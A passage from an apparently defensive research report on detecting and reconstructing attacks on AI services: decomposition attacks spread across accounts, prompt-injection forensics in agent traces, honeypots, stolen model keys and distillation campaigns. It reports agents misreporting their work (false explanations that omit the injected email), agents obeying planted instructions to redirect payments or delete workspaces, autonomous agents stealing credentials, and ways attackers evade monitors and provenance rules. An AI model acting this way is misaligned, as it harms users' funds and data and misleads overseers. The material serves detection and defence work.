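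The harmless conversations came from public records of agents that write code, use websites or perform similar tasks. Brown and colleagues treated the security exercises as forbidden but allowed ordinary programming and defensive security work. If the harmless conversations included few security professionals, the monitor had few chances to mistake them for attackers, although they are the customers it would be most likely to refuse.

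Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found two weaknesses, which the researchers used to improve the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) because attackers kept trying variants of the same prompt from different accounts.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences using harmless traffic that was much harder to distinguish from an attack. They collected 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests that used the same capabilities as the attacks' parts. A defence was allowed to deny at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded one of these limits, even one with an exact map from each request to the operation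 it performed. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded within two.

Sun and colleagues also proved that, for an attacker who has a fixed strategy and does not retry, the best possible balance between security and usefulness depends only on how harmless requests for the same capabilities are grouped. Refusing a combination of capabilities that customers often need for legitimate work blocks those customers too. A monitor that could collect all of an attacker's requests could stop the attack, but the provider could not link the accounts these attackers used.

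This result is much worse than Brown and colleagues', probably largely because of the choice of harmless traffic. A monitor can distinguish security exercises from ordinary programming by the subject of the requests, but the subject doesn't help when the harmless requests are for the same things as the attack requests.

### How the test traffic differs from a real service

| Experiment | Accounts | Harmless traffic | Amount of attack traffic |
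|---|---|---|---|
| Juuti and colleagues | One known account per client | Mostly images from research datasets | Attack and harmless streams tested separately |
| Chen and colleagues | A history for each known account | Images from a research dataset | Attack and harmless streams tested separately |
| Li and colleagues | No account information needed | Images from research datasets | Attack and harmless streams tested separately |
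| Liu and colleagues | No account information needed | Mostly text from research datasets | 5% to 100% of queries in attack windows |
| Khilar, query text | Links between accounts unknown | Real chatbot conversations | 14% to 50% of accounts |
| Khilar, timing | A fifth of the group already known | Real service logs | 11 simulated groups among 1,611 to 3,069 accounts |
| Brown and colleagues | Links between accounts unknown | Public records of agents | 1 in 11 or 1 in 101 conversations |
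| Sun and colleagues | Links between accounts unknown | Requests matched to the attacks' capabilities | 91 tasks alongside 11,393 matched requests |

Most of these attack shares are far above the 1 in 100,000 requests in the earlier base-rate example. For a detector that judges each account separately, such as PRADA, a reader can calculate precision for a rarer attack from the measured recall and false positive rate. That calculation is too optimistic for detectors that pool traffic, because their recall also falls as attacks become rarer. For example, the MMD detector's recall fell from 93.7% to 59.0% when the attacker's share went from 10% to 5%, and these figures are not enough to estimate its recall at 0.1%.

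The tests can also make false alarm rates seem more certain than they are. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* independent trials, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 3/*n*. In one experiment, Khilar's monitor raised none in 960 harmless windows, but the windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week are not independent. With 24 weeks as the trials, the result rules out only rates above about 12%, whereas 960 independent windows would have ruled out rates above about 0.3%. By the same calculation, Juuti and colleagues' 30 simulated clients would rule out only rates above 10% of clients, even if real clients behaved like the simulated ones.

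Real logs provide realistic traffic but usually don't show who was an attacker. In one hour of the Chutes logs, Khilar's search found a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If a program had assigned the requests at random, many of the counts would have differed from the average by more than 13. The near-equal counts strongly suggest that one program was assigning requests to the accounts in turn. The logs don't show whether its owner was a reseller, a company with several accounts or someone copying the model, so Khilar could not tell whether the group was an attack or a false alarm.

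## Experiments on reconstructing attacks from agent traces

Khilar could see when the 46 accounts sent their requests, but not what anyone did with the answers. When a model works as an agent, its trace also records what it read and did, so an investigator can try to reconstruct the whole attack. Suppose a company's agent pays an invoice into the wrong account. Someone may *notice* the attack when the supplier complains. An investigator may then *locate* its start, perhaps in an email the agent read before paying. To *prove the cause*, the investigator must show that the agent would have paid the right account without that email. Most experiments measure only one of these three tasks, and a method can do well at one and badly at another.

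### Why an agent's trace is harder to read than a chat log

One interaction record usually contains both a question to a chatbot and its answer. An agent's run may take dozens or hundreds of steps, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), and a single early decision can ruin it.

The harmful step in an attack may look normal. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs from AgentDojo, a public test environment for prompt injection that includes a simulated bank. Both agents read the inbox, looked up past transactions and sent money. One paid a supplier whose account was in the transaction history, while the other paid an attacker whose account number appeared only in the text of an email. The names and order of the tool calls were identical, so an investigator would need the contents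 of the calls to tell the runs apart.

Those contents can go missing in the *harness*, the software around the model that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) collects evidence of several ways this happens. When a conversation gets too long, many harnesses replace its older parts with a summary. In one set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. An investigator who has the original request but not the summary could easily conclude that the agent ignored an instruction it no longer had. Harnesses also merge entries in long-term memory. In 48 of 49 tested combinations of model and memory system, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use.

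An exact copy of the prompt is sometimes not enough to explain an agent's decision. The server running a model caches the model's intermediate calculations, and these can remain after the harness cancels part of a task. In 25 of 63 audited cases, the remaining calculations changed a later decision even though the cancelled text was no longer in the prompt.

Public collections of agent traces, which researchers use to test detection methods, also have gaps. Kekatos and colleagues examined three and found no real timestamps in any of them. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs they examined recorded an approval, because AgentDojo's simulated user sends only one message and cannot approve anything later. An approval field added to the log would stay empty. In another benchmark, whose rules require the agent to ask before changing anything, 52.5% of runs contained the user's permission before the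 change.

### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to pay a joiner's latest invoice. The agent sends £1,850 to account 7731, but the joiner's account is 2204. The trace holds these records, with invented values:

| Record | Contents | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Pay the joiner's latest invoice" | The manager gave no account number |
| Step 1, result of reading the inbox | An email with the invoice and the line "our account is now 7731" | The number 7731 reached the agent before the payment |
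| Step 2, result of the transaction lookup | Earlier payments to the joiner at 2204 | The agent also had the usual number |
| Step 3, tool call | send_money: £1,850 to 7731 | What the agent submitted |
| Step 3, result | Accepted, payment P-318 | What the payment tool returned |
| Step 3, agent's explanation | "Paying the account on file. Source: in-3" | That the agent wrote this |
| Table of input labels | in-3 = result of step 1 | Which record the agent cited |

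The tool call shows what the agent submitted, even if the explanation differs. To find where the number came from, the investigator searches every earlier record for 7731 and finds it only in the email. That is only its first recorded appearance, since it could have come from an input that the harness failed to log. An exact search would also miss the number if it were written with spaces. Without a record of the manager's request, the investigator could not rule out that the manager typed 7731.

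The agent's explanation is false, because the account on file was 2204, but the investigator knows this only from the other records. The agent's citation does lead to the email, but an explanation can also leave out the most important document. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, ran AgentDojo's banking agents with attackers' instructions hidden in their inputs. In one set of 54 attack runs, four led to a harmful action with a recorded link to an earlier input. In all four, the sources the agent listed for its first harmful action omitted the input with the attacker's text, although in two runs it had cited that input earlier. These four runs used the same model and task, so they don't indicate how common such omissions are.

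Software can check where a payee came from. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flags a transfer unless its payee appeared earlier as a party in account data. On AgentDojo's banking runs, it flagged 70.0% of successful attacks and 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 79.2% and 44.0% for a rule that flagged every transfer. There were only 25 harmless runs, but the improvement also held when they pooled 700 harmless runs from many models.

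An attacker who knows about the rule can evade it by writing the account number in the format of account data. When one such line was added to the text the agent read, the rule passed 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by accepting a recipient only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent had actually made. With this change, the added line no longer got any flagged transfers through, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. The revised rule would still fail against an attacker who controlled the lookup tool.

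### Correct answers that the evidence doesn't support

The last row of the payment table is easy to lose when someone exports a trace for an investigator. Without it, "in-3" could mean the email, the transaction history or something else. Yun and colleagues tested whether language models detect this kind of gap. They gave traces of 64 recorded actions from AgentDojo's bank to two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to find the earlier records that contained a particular value, such as an account number, and identify which ones the agent had cited.

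In 28 of the cases, nobody could establish the citation without the table of labels, so the correct response was to say that the evidence was insufficient.

| Model and evidence | Correctly declined | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with table | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
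| Sonnet, with table | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Luna's two remaining answers with the table were wrong in other ways.

Of Sonnet's 26 guesses, 22 were right, but an investigator with the same evidence could not tell which four were wrong. Sonnet had also found the value's earlier locations correctly in all 64 cases, so a test of that skill alone would have made it look reliable. Asking a second model would not have helped much, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer.

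A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the labels answered or declined correctly every time, while the language models got 12 to 16 of the 64 citation answers wrong even with the full table. For questions like these, an investigator should probably use such a program and save the language model for questions that need judgement. Yun and colleagues removed the tables themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often real logs lack them. No human investigators took part.

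### Noticing that an attack happened

An early experiment used language models to find attacks in other models' logs. *Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis* (2024) evaluated 13 models on prompt-to-SQL attacks, in which an attacker's prompt makes an application's model write a harmful database command. Some of the models were useful for finding these attacks, and performance depended on how much text a model could read at once and on its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is.

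Maxim Chernyshev's team then tested 12 models on 1,046 simulated attacks on agents. They report in *When AI Investigates AI* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet captured the important facts, such as those needed for a timeline, with 86% accuracy. Requiring the models to be more confident before reporting an attack raised precision but substantially lowered recall. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since they used much weaker models than those available in late 2026.

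Having a stronger model read every step is expensive, as described earlier. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that first applies rules that take little compute. Some rules check the action an agent is about to take, while others check for sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the preceding trace and rates the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones flag the run. A language model also rewrote the rules and the auditing model's instructions over five rounds, using examples of earlier mistakes.

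The test used 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, of which 81 were unsafe. Some of the unsafe runs involved malicious requests, and others involved careless agents.

| Method | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Model audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules first | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rewritten rules first | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

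The rewritten rules cut the number of tokens by 69%. They also appeared to halve the false alarms, but only from eight safe runs to four, and the same system flagged eight of 33 safe runs in a separate group. At the lower false-alarm rate of 5.9%, a company with 100 unsafe runs among 100,000 would get about 73 correct alerts and 5,900 false ones.

Zhang and colleagues also counted a trace as detected when Anthropic's safeguards blocked the auditor from processing it. Fourteen of the 59 detections depended entirely on such a refusal, and without them the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. One task triggered a refusal because it asked for screenshots "silently", and removing that word prevented the refusal. A company could reasonably have a person check every refused trace, but a refusal isn't evidence that the auditor understood the attack.

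The full audit detected ten unsafe runs that the cheaper system missed. In five of them, no rule had selected the action that showed the run was unsafe. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the trace recorded by element number, so the rules had no information about which button the agent had pressed. With better logging, the system might have caught these two without a better model.

### Locating the step where it began

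Much of the research on locating the step responsible for a failure concerns ordinary failures, not attacks. Who&When, for example, is a public collection of 184 failed runs in which people have marked the agent and step responsible. When it appeared in 2025, the best of three methods identified the right step in only 14.2% of cases. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7% by linking each step to the earlier steps whose content it used, then following suspected errors through those links. The same method reached 80.3% on 300 runs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro.

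Who&When Pro, the newer collection, is much easier than Who&When, at least for current models. A model shown the whole trace and asked for the faulty step identified it 17.9% of the time on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro. In Who&When, according to *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), the step marked as faulty is typically the earliest visible mistake and not necessarily the one that ruined the run. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the builders of Who&When Pro inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. The marked step therefore caused the failure, though an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. Neither collection includes an attacker who is trying to mislead the investigator.

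Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, worked on deliberate attacks. Their system, Agent-BOM, joins an agent's records into a graph. Some points in the graph stand for lasting parts of the agent, such as its model, tools and long-term memory, and others for what happens during a run, such as inputs, reasoning and actions. In one staged attack on the OpenClaw assistant, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule to memory and carried it out in a later session. Agent-BOM reconstructed the deletion in four stages:

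1. It found a suspicious entry point, the tool call with the deletion command.
2. It traced the command backward to the agent's memory, and from there to the outside message that planted it.
3. It traced the call forward to its result, which confirmed that the workspace was gone.
4. It compared the path, including whether its source was trusted, with a rule for that type of attack.

The graph connects two sessions, which an identifier for a single request cannot do. Li, Zhang and colleagues also reconstructed attacks involving a malicious weather tool, a tampered message between agents and a rogue agent that got another agent to send email without permission. The researchers planted the attacks in all four case studies, and they report no detection rate and no tests on harmless runs. They also had to modify OpenClaw to capture how it assembled each prompt, because an ordinary log would have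 left gaps in the graph.

Shah and Kathrotia measured how much such gaps matter. They built 240 runs and planted a fault in half of them, such as a hidden instruction with a forged source or a summary that dropped one of the user's constraints. Their logging software creates a record whenever the harness moves content between the prompt, the history, the memory and the outside world. They compared these logs with simpler ones and with versions that lacked certain fields.

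| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Starting step found |
|---|---|---|
| Events in OpenTelemetry's format | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| All transfers of content | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| All transfers, without links between pieces of text | not reported | 48.3% |
| All transfers, without approvals and cache identifiers | not reported | 65.0% |
| All transfers, without the changes made by summaries | not reported | 83.3% |

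The OpenTelemetry version also flagged 35% of the harmless runs, while the tool log and the full records flagged none. The extra records averaged 524 bytes each.

The 98.3% is close to a best case, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of faults their records were designed to reveal. They have not yet tested the software on live agents in ordinary use. Still, the two simpler logs missed most of these faults because they lacked the records needed to trace them.

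### Proving the cause

In the payment case, the account number is strong evidence because the agent could hardly have guessed 7731. Many harmful actions leave no such clue. If an agent deletes a file after reading ten documents, a complete trace contains all ten but may not show which of them, if any, prompted the deletion.

To test whether a passage caused an agent's action, an investigator can remove it, run the model again and see whether the action changes. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses this method, called leave-one-out, to measure how much an untrusted passage influences an agent. Leave-one-out is a stronger test than looking for the document that best explains the action, which relies on plausibility. *AttriGuard* (2026) warns that attackers can easily manipulate judgements made on that basis.

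A related method tests decisions instead of passages. Jaineet Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-service agent that reads a hidden instruction and issues a refund. His software returns to a chosen step, lets the model decide again and continues the run from there. It does this many times, because the same model can make different decisions from the same prompt. With invented counts, 20 reruns from each step might give:

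| Step repeated | Runs that still end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 8 of 20 |
| Decide what to do | 8 of 20 |
| Issue the refund | 20 of 20 |
| Write the confirmation | 20 of 20 |

Rerunning from the lookup seems to prevent as many refunds as rerunning from the decision, but only because the agent then also makes a new decision. The software therefore picks the latest step from which a rerun still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In this case, it picks the decision, which comes one step before the tool call that an investigator might blame.

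This rule found the right step in an artificial three-step system where the cause of the failure was known in advance. For failures that require two mistakes together, Jaineet Shah uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. In a test where two steps were jointly responsible, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to a third. These tests show that the calculations work, but not that they would identify the cause of a real attack.

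Replaying a real attack is harder. The investigator needs the exact prompt, tool definitions and history at the chosen step, so a field missing from the trace can prevent the replay. The investigator must also simulate the tools, because repeating a payment would send the money again. A model hosted by a provider may respond differently to the same input, even with its temperature set to zero.

Yun and colleagues ran into this last problem when they tried to test a suspected cause by removing it. Only one of their cases was suitable for the test. They ran it twice unchanged and twice without the suspected source, and the harmful action did not recur in any of the four runs. If they had run only the version without the source, removing it would have seemed to prevent the harm.

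## Honeypots and planted credentials

A *honeypot* is a system or credential that defenders set out as bait. It has no customers, so defenders can't mistake a customer's request for an attack. Defenders can also plant a single key or link, often called a canary token, where a thief might look, and set an alert for its first use.

### Why most alerts from bait are real

The detector in the earlier base-rate example raised about 10,000 false alarms a day because it checked nearly 10 million harmless requests. Planted keys raise few false alarms, however much ordinary traffic there is, because harmless requests almost never use them. Suppose a company plants 50 keys, and in a year thieves use three of them and the company's own security scanner tries a fourth by accident. Analysts have four alerts to check all year, and three of them are real, so precision is 75%.

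But recall may be very low, because a thief who never comes across one of the 50 keys sets off no alert.

Innocent people sometimes use decoys too. Security Arsenal describes a decoy model server that strangers found, relabelled with the names of popular models and listed in directories of "free" services. A developer's coding agent then sent it a whole working session, including the conversation history and a list of the developer's files. The developer probably thought the service was genuine.

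### Permiso's leaked key

The theft of paid access to language models is often called *LLMjacking*, a term from Brucato (2024), which describes the operation that Sysdig found. Sysdig estimated that such a theft could cost the victim $46,000 a day. This is a worst case, which assumes that the thieves use 500,000 tokens a minute, the limit at the time, in each of four regions for 24 hours, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens.

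The security company Permiso had seen similar thefts at its clients since February 2024, mostly with keys exposed on GitHub. None of these clients had turned on Amazon Bedrock's prompt logging, so Permiso could not tell what the thieves wanted the models for. To find out, Permiso built a honeypot with prompt logging turned on, which it describes in *When AI Gets Hijacked*. Few other experiments have recorded so much of what thieves did with a working key, though this one is now mainly of historical interest.

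Permiso left an AWS key in a file on GitHub on 25 June 2024, and attempts to use it on Bedrock began within minutes. AWS noticed the exposed key that day and sent a warning. On 1 August it restricted the key, but the restriction didn't yet cover Bedrock. Heavy use began on 5 August, 41 days after the leak, and the honeypot recorded more than 75,000 successful model calls in two days. AWS stepped in about 35 hours after the heavy use began. A real company could have cancelled the key after the first warning, so the experiment doesn't show how long a theft would normally last.

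Access records alone would have shown that someone had stolen a key and made a huge number of calls, and which model each call used. They would also have shown that almost all the calls came from one address in Moldova, which hosted no public service and gave Permiso no further leads. The prompts showed that somebody was running a sexual role-play service for many users and using standard jailbreaks to get around the models' safeguards. A small share of the conversations involved the sexual exploitation of children. Almost every character name that Permiso looked up also appeared on one public role-play site, but anyone could have copied the names, and Permiso did not identify the operator.

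Turning on prompt logging may have affected who used the honeypot. According to Permiso, the most popular program for sharing stolen keys refuses by default to use an AWS key if prompt logging is on, and some visitors to the honeypot checked that setting. The 75,000 prompts therefore came from someone who either didn't check or didn't mind being logged, and more careful thieves may want the models for other purposes. Prompt logging might also deter some thieves from using a company's models, as well as collecting evidence about the rest.

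### The sequence in cloud logs

Sysdig, Permiso and AWS describe much the same steps, although few intruders take all of them:

1. The intruder finds out which models the account can use, by listing them or by trying one. Sysdig's attackers sent a deliberately invalid request. The type of error told them whether the key had access, and the model never had to write an answer.
2. The intruder checks usage limits and whether the account logs prompts. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* adds that some intruders ask for a higher limit.
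3. If a model isn't available, the intruder requests access to it, sometimes by resubmitting a form that the company filled in earlier.
4. The intruder starts sending prompts, or connects the key to a service that sends other people's.

CloudTrail, Amazon's record of account activity, can show all of this, but an analyst could easily miss parts of it. AWS records requests for higher limits under a separate service, so a search of Bedrock's events won't find them. It also classes model calls as read-only, so an analyst who filters the log for changes won't see them.

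Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* joins two of the steps. It raises an alert when one long-term key successfully lists the models and then successfully calls one within 15 minutes. A long-term key works until somebody cancels it. Most finished applications use temporary credentials instead, so Elastic considers this combination unusual. The rule runs every ten minutes and searches the last 30 minutes of records so that it doesn't miss a pair of events that spans two runs.

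These invented cases show what it catches:

| Events | Alert? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thief lists models with key A at 03:12 and calls one with key A at 03:19 | Yes | Same key, seven minutes apart |
| Thief lists models with key A at 03:12 and calls one with key A at 03:40 | No | More than 15 minutes apart |
| Thief lists models with key A at 03:12 and calls one with key B at 03:19 | No | Different keys |
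| Thief calls a model with key A without listing any | No | No listing to join |
| Developer lists models with key C at 10:05 and calls one with key C at 10:09 | Yes | False alarm |

Elastic says developers are the likely source of false alarms, because engineers new to Bedrock naturally look at the list and then try something. If 20 engineers with long-term keys each did this once a month, analysts would get 20 false alarms, most of which they could resolve by checking the key's owner and network address. Elastic also recommends moving all Bedrock work to temporary credentials. After that change, a long-term key on Bedrock works almost like a planted credential, because nobody should be using one. Permiso suggests narrower rules on the same principle, such as an alert when a long-term key calls a function that only Amazon's web console should use.

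An intruder with enough permissions may also turn prompt logging off. The company then loses the text of later prompts, but CloudTrail records the change as a control-plane event, with the account, time and network address. Companies seldom have a good reason to turn off logging, so an alert on every such change should produce few false alarms. An analyst can phone the administrator whose account made the change and ask about it. The record is especially useful when a request for a higher limit and a burst of model calls follow within minutes. But prompt logging is off by default, and a company that never turned it on will not have this record.

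### Secrets planted in two million prompts

A company that sends prompts to an outside provider usually cannot see who reads them. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested this by planting secrets in prompts. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports sending about two million of these prompts. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* gives many of the details.

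From July to November 2026, Dragos sent prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services, including routers, which forward customers' requests to other companies' models. The secrets included web links and AWS keys to empty accounts with full logging. Dragos used each secret only once, so an alert showed which prompt had leaked, along with the model, router and privacy setting.

Attackers used secrets from prompts that had gone to three hosting providers, none of which knew of a breach until Dragos told them. In the largest case, they took a couple of hundred AWS keys from prompts sent to one provider. Dragos had sent each key in a single request during a few short periods in late October, and the attackers stole every request it sent to that provider in those periods. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, and Dragos concluded that somebody was copying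 traffic where it entered the provider's systems. That would explain why a customer's instruction not to store prompts gave no protection, and the provider's interaction records might have looked normal.

The keys also let Dragos watch what the thieves did next. The thieves tested some of the keys within hours, searched the empty accounts for files and secrets, and tried to turn on Bedrock models. They also tried to create new Bedrock keys and new users, which would have kept their access open after the owner cancelled the original key. Elastic's rule could miss such an intruder because it tracks only one key. In another case, somebody used secrets from two providers together, almost immediately, from one rented server. Neither provider could have linked the two uses from its own logs.

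A couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts is about one in 10,000, but that rate doesn't measure the risk to an average customer, because the thefts happened in a few short periods at one provider, when the attackers took everything Dragos sent. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* points out that real customers' requests passed through the same systems and that the attackers almost certainly copied those too. The attackers may also have copied other test prompts without trying the secrets in them.

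Some leaks required no break-in because sellers on a marketplace for model access offered the lowest prices, turned on request logging and read what customers sent. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them into a login screen by hand. A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence than a password typed by hand, because software on the route may open links automatically. But somebody must have kept a copy of one prompt that Dragos sent, because 24 days later somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and people opened the link on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai within two minutes.

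ThreatCluster's *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security* summarises a smaller test of 28 paid and 400 free routers. Seventeen of the 428 routers (4%) accessed planted AWS credentials. A cautious company would probably avoid the free services that made up most of the sample.

### Decoy servers in 2026

Other honeypots imitate the machines that companies use to run models, including gateways, which often hold keys for several providers. Amazon's MadPot network has tens of thousands of decoys of many kinds. According to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026), attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against all other technologies rose by 80%. Half of the new AI decoys received their first attack within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years earlier.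 *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) lists the main targets as self-hosted model servers, gateways and MCP servers.

These figures count attempts, and a few attackers can make many of them. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that the security company GreyNoise logged more than 91,000 attack sessions on a fake AI system between October 2025 and January 2026. In one of the two campaigns GreyNoise found, two network addresses sent tens of thousands of requests. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes nearly 600 attack requests from eight addresses over six weeks, all against a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway.

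A filter on the text of prompts would not have helped against GreyNoise's visitors. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) reports that they sent the harmless prompt "hi" 32,716 times, apparently to learn which model would answer. The two addresses they used also had a history of attacks on more than 200 other software flaws. An analyst with access records could have found both the abnormal repetition and the addresses' history without reading a prompt.

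Defenders have to decide what permissions to give a planted key. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that handed out AWS credentials with no permissions at all. On 29 August a program in Tokyo took 17 sets and within ten seconds was trying them on the cheapest of Amazon's text models. AWS denied every call, so the owners paid nothing for model use, but they couldn't tell whether the thief wanted to resell the keys, use them or find out what else they gave access to. Permiso could answer that kind of question because its key worked, but this meant letting its honeypot run a criminal's service for two days.

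Elastic's rule would have missed the Tokyo thief, because the credentials were temporary and none of the calls succeeded. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels that did not appear in the decoys' logs tried another set of credentials. The owners knew of that theft only because the attempt to use them triggered an alert.

Software agents now try to use planted credentials too. Clubic describes one that connected to a decoy MCP server and, in 348 milliseconds, found the tool offering fake cloud credentials. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including a request for a Bedrock key. AWS has moderate confidence that the agent was working on its own.

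A decoy that poses as a model provider can collect more, because an agent sends its whole working context with each request. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that attackers' agents sent MadPot decoys requests containing their operating memory. The agents had spent about a month stealing model keys and using them to make the model calls needed to find more. The records named hundreds of targets, though some may not have been breached. An ordinary access record would have contained only the agents' connections to the decoy.

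Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes an attack on LiteLLM that left little evidence on disk. The attacker started a cryptocurrency miner, deleted the installation files and sent command output back in the description of a fake MCP tool. A company that doesn't log tool descriptions would have no record of that output.

### Attackers who never touch the bait

None of these experiments can show how common attacks are on real deployments. A decoy open to the whole internet receives every automated scan, while a company's model may sit behind a gateway that blocks most of them. The number of attempts also depends on how many decoys the researchers run and which products the decoys imitate. Researchers would need records from a representative group of companies to estimate how often companies suffer such thefts.

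An unused planted key doesn't prove that the place it was planted is safe. A thief may have copied the key and kept it for later, or suspected a trap. Intruders who check logging settings before they send a prompt are already avoiding one kind of trap, and the most careful may use only credentials whose owner they know.

Bait is also of little use against model extraction through ordinary accounts, because someone who pays for access and collects a model's answers does not need a stolen key or an exposed server. To find that person, the provider has to search its customers' records, where harmless users again outnumber attackers.

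## What model providers have found in their own logs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's evidence comes from real traffic, unlike the evidence from most of the experiments described earlier, but outsiders cannot check it against the logs.

### Three campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the three companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans.

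| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts asked for | Records that identified the company, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning; grading of answers; inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata, which led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
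| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; use of tools | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched public product plans |

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each over the whole campaign. A busy programmer could reach that number in a few weeks, so a simple limit on requests per account might have missed most of these accounts.

Anthropic found signs of coordination by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, which suggested that a program was spreading work among them. Anthropic also saw repeated prompts. Its example, which is similar to the ones it saw, asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The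 laboratory detectors described earlier look for similar concentration in query text, but a provider can also check payment details.

Coordination doesn't show who is in charge, so Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata (information that accompanies a prompt), infrastructure details and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who saw the same actors on their own platforms. It says it is highly confident in all three attributions. The partners' reports are useful because they come from separate logs. The match with MiniMax's product plans is weaker evidence, since many AI companies were building coding agents at the time. Anthropic doesn't publish the metadata or list the fields it used, perhaps because the companies would then change them.

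Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch would be weak evidence on its own.

### Linking accounts step by step

Anthropic says it has tools for finding coordinated accounts but doesn't explain how they work. A simple method has six steps:

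1. For each account, collect details such as a hash of the payment card, the network addresses, the client software and the minutes in which it was active.
2. Ignore details that many unrelated accounts share, such as the address of a large office building.
3. Join accounts that share a rare detail, such as a card, into small groups.
4. Compare the groups' timing and prompts, and join groups that match closely.
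5. Add up each combined group's activity and compare the total with a limit for groups.
6. Have an analyst look for an innocent explanation before closing any accounts.

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts and raises an alert when one account sends more than 1,000 requests in a day, or when a group of accounts sends more than 50,000. An attacker has 100 accounts that each send 900 requests a day. The attacker uses ten cards to pay for them, with ten accounts on each card, and runs them from one program. The program crashes and restarts twice in the night, so all 100 accounts stop and resume in the same minutes.

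| Evidence used | What the service sees | Requests per day | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 separate accounts | 900 each | No |
| Shared cards | Ten groups of ten accounts | 9,000 each | No |
| Shared cards, then timing | One group of 100 accounts | 90,000 | Yes |

The order of the steps matters because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of accounts. If the service compared the timing of every account with every other, it would have about 5 billion pairs to check, and only 4,950 of them would be pairs of the attacker's accounts. If 1 in every 10,000 unrelated pairs matched by chance, the service would find about 500,000 false links, and only about 1% of all the links would be real.

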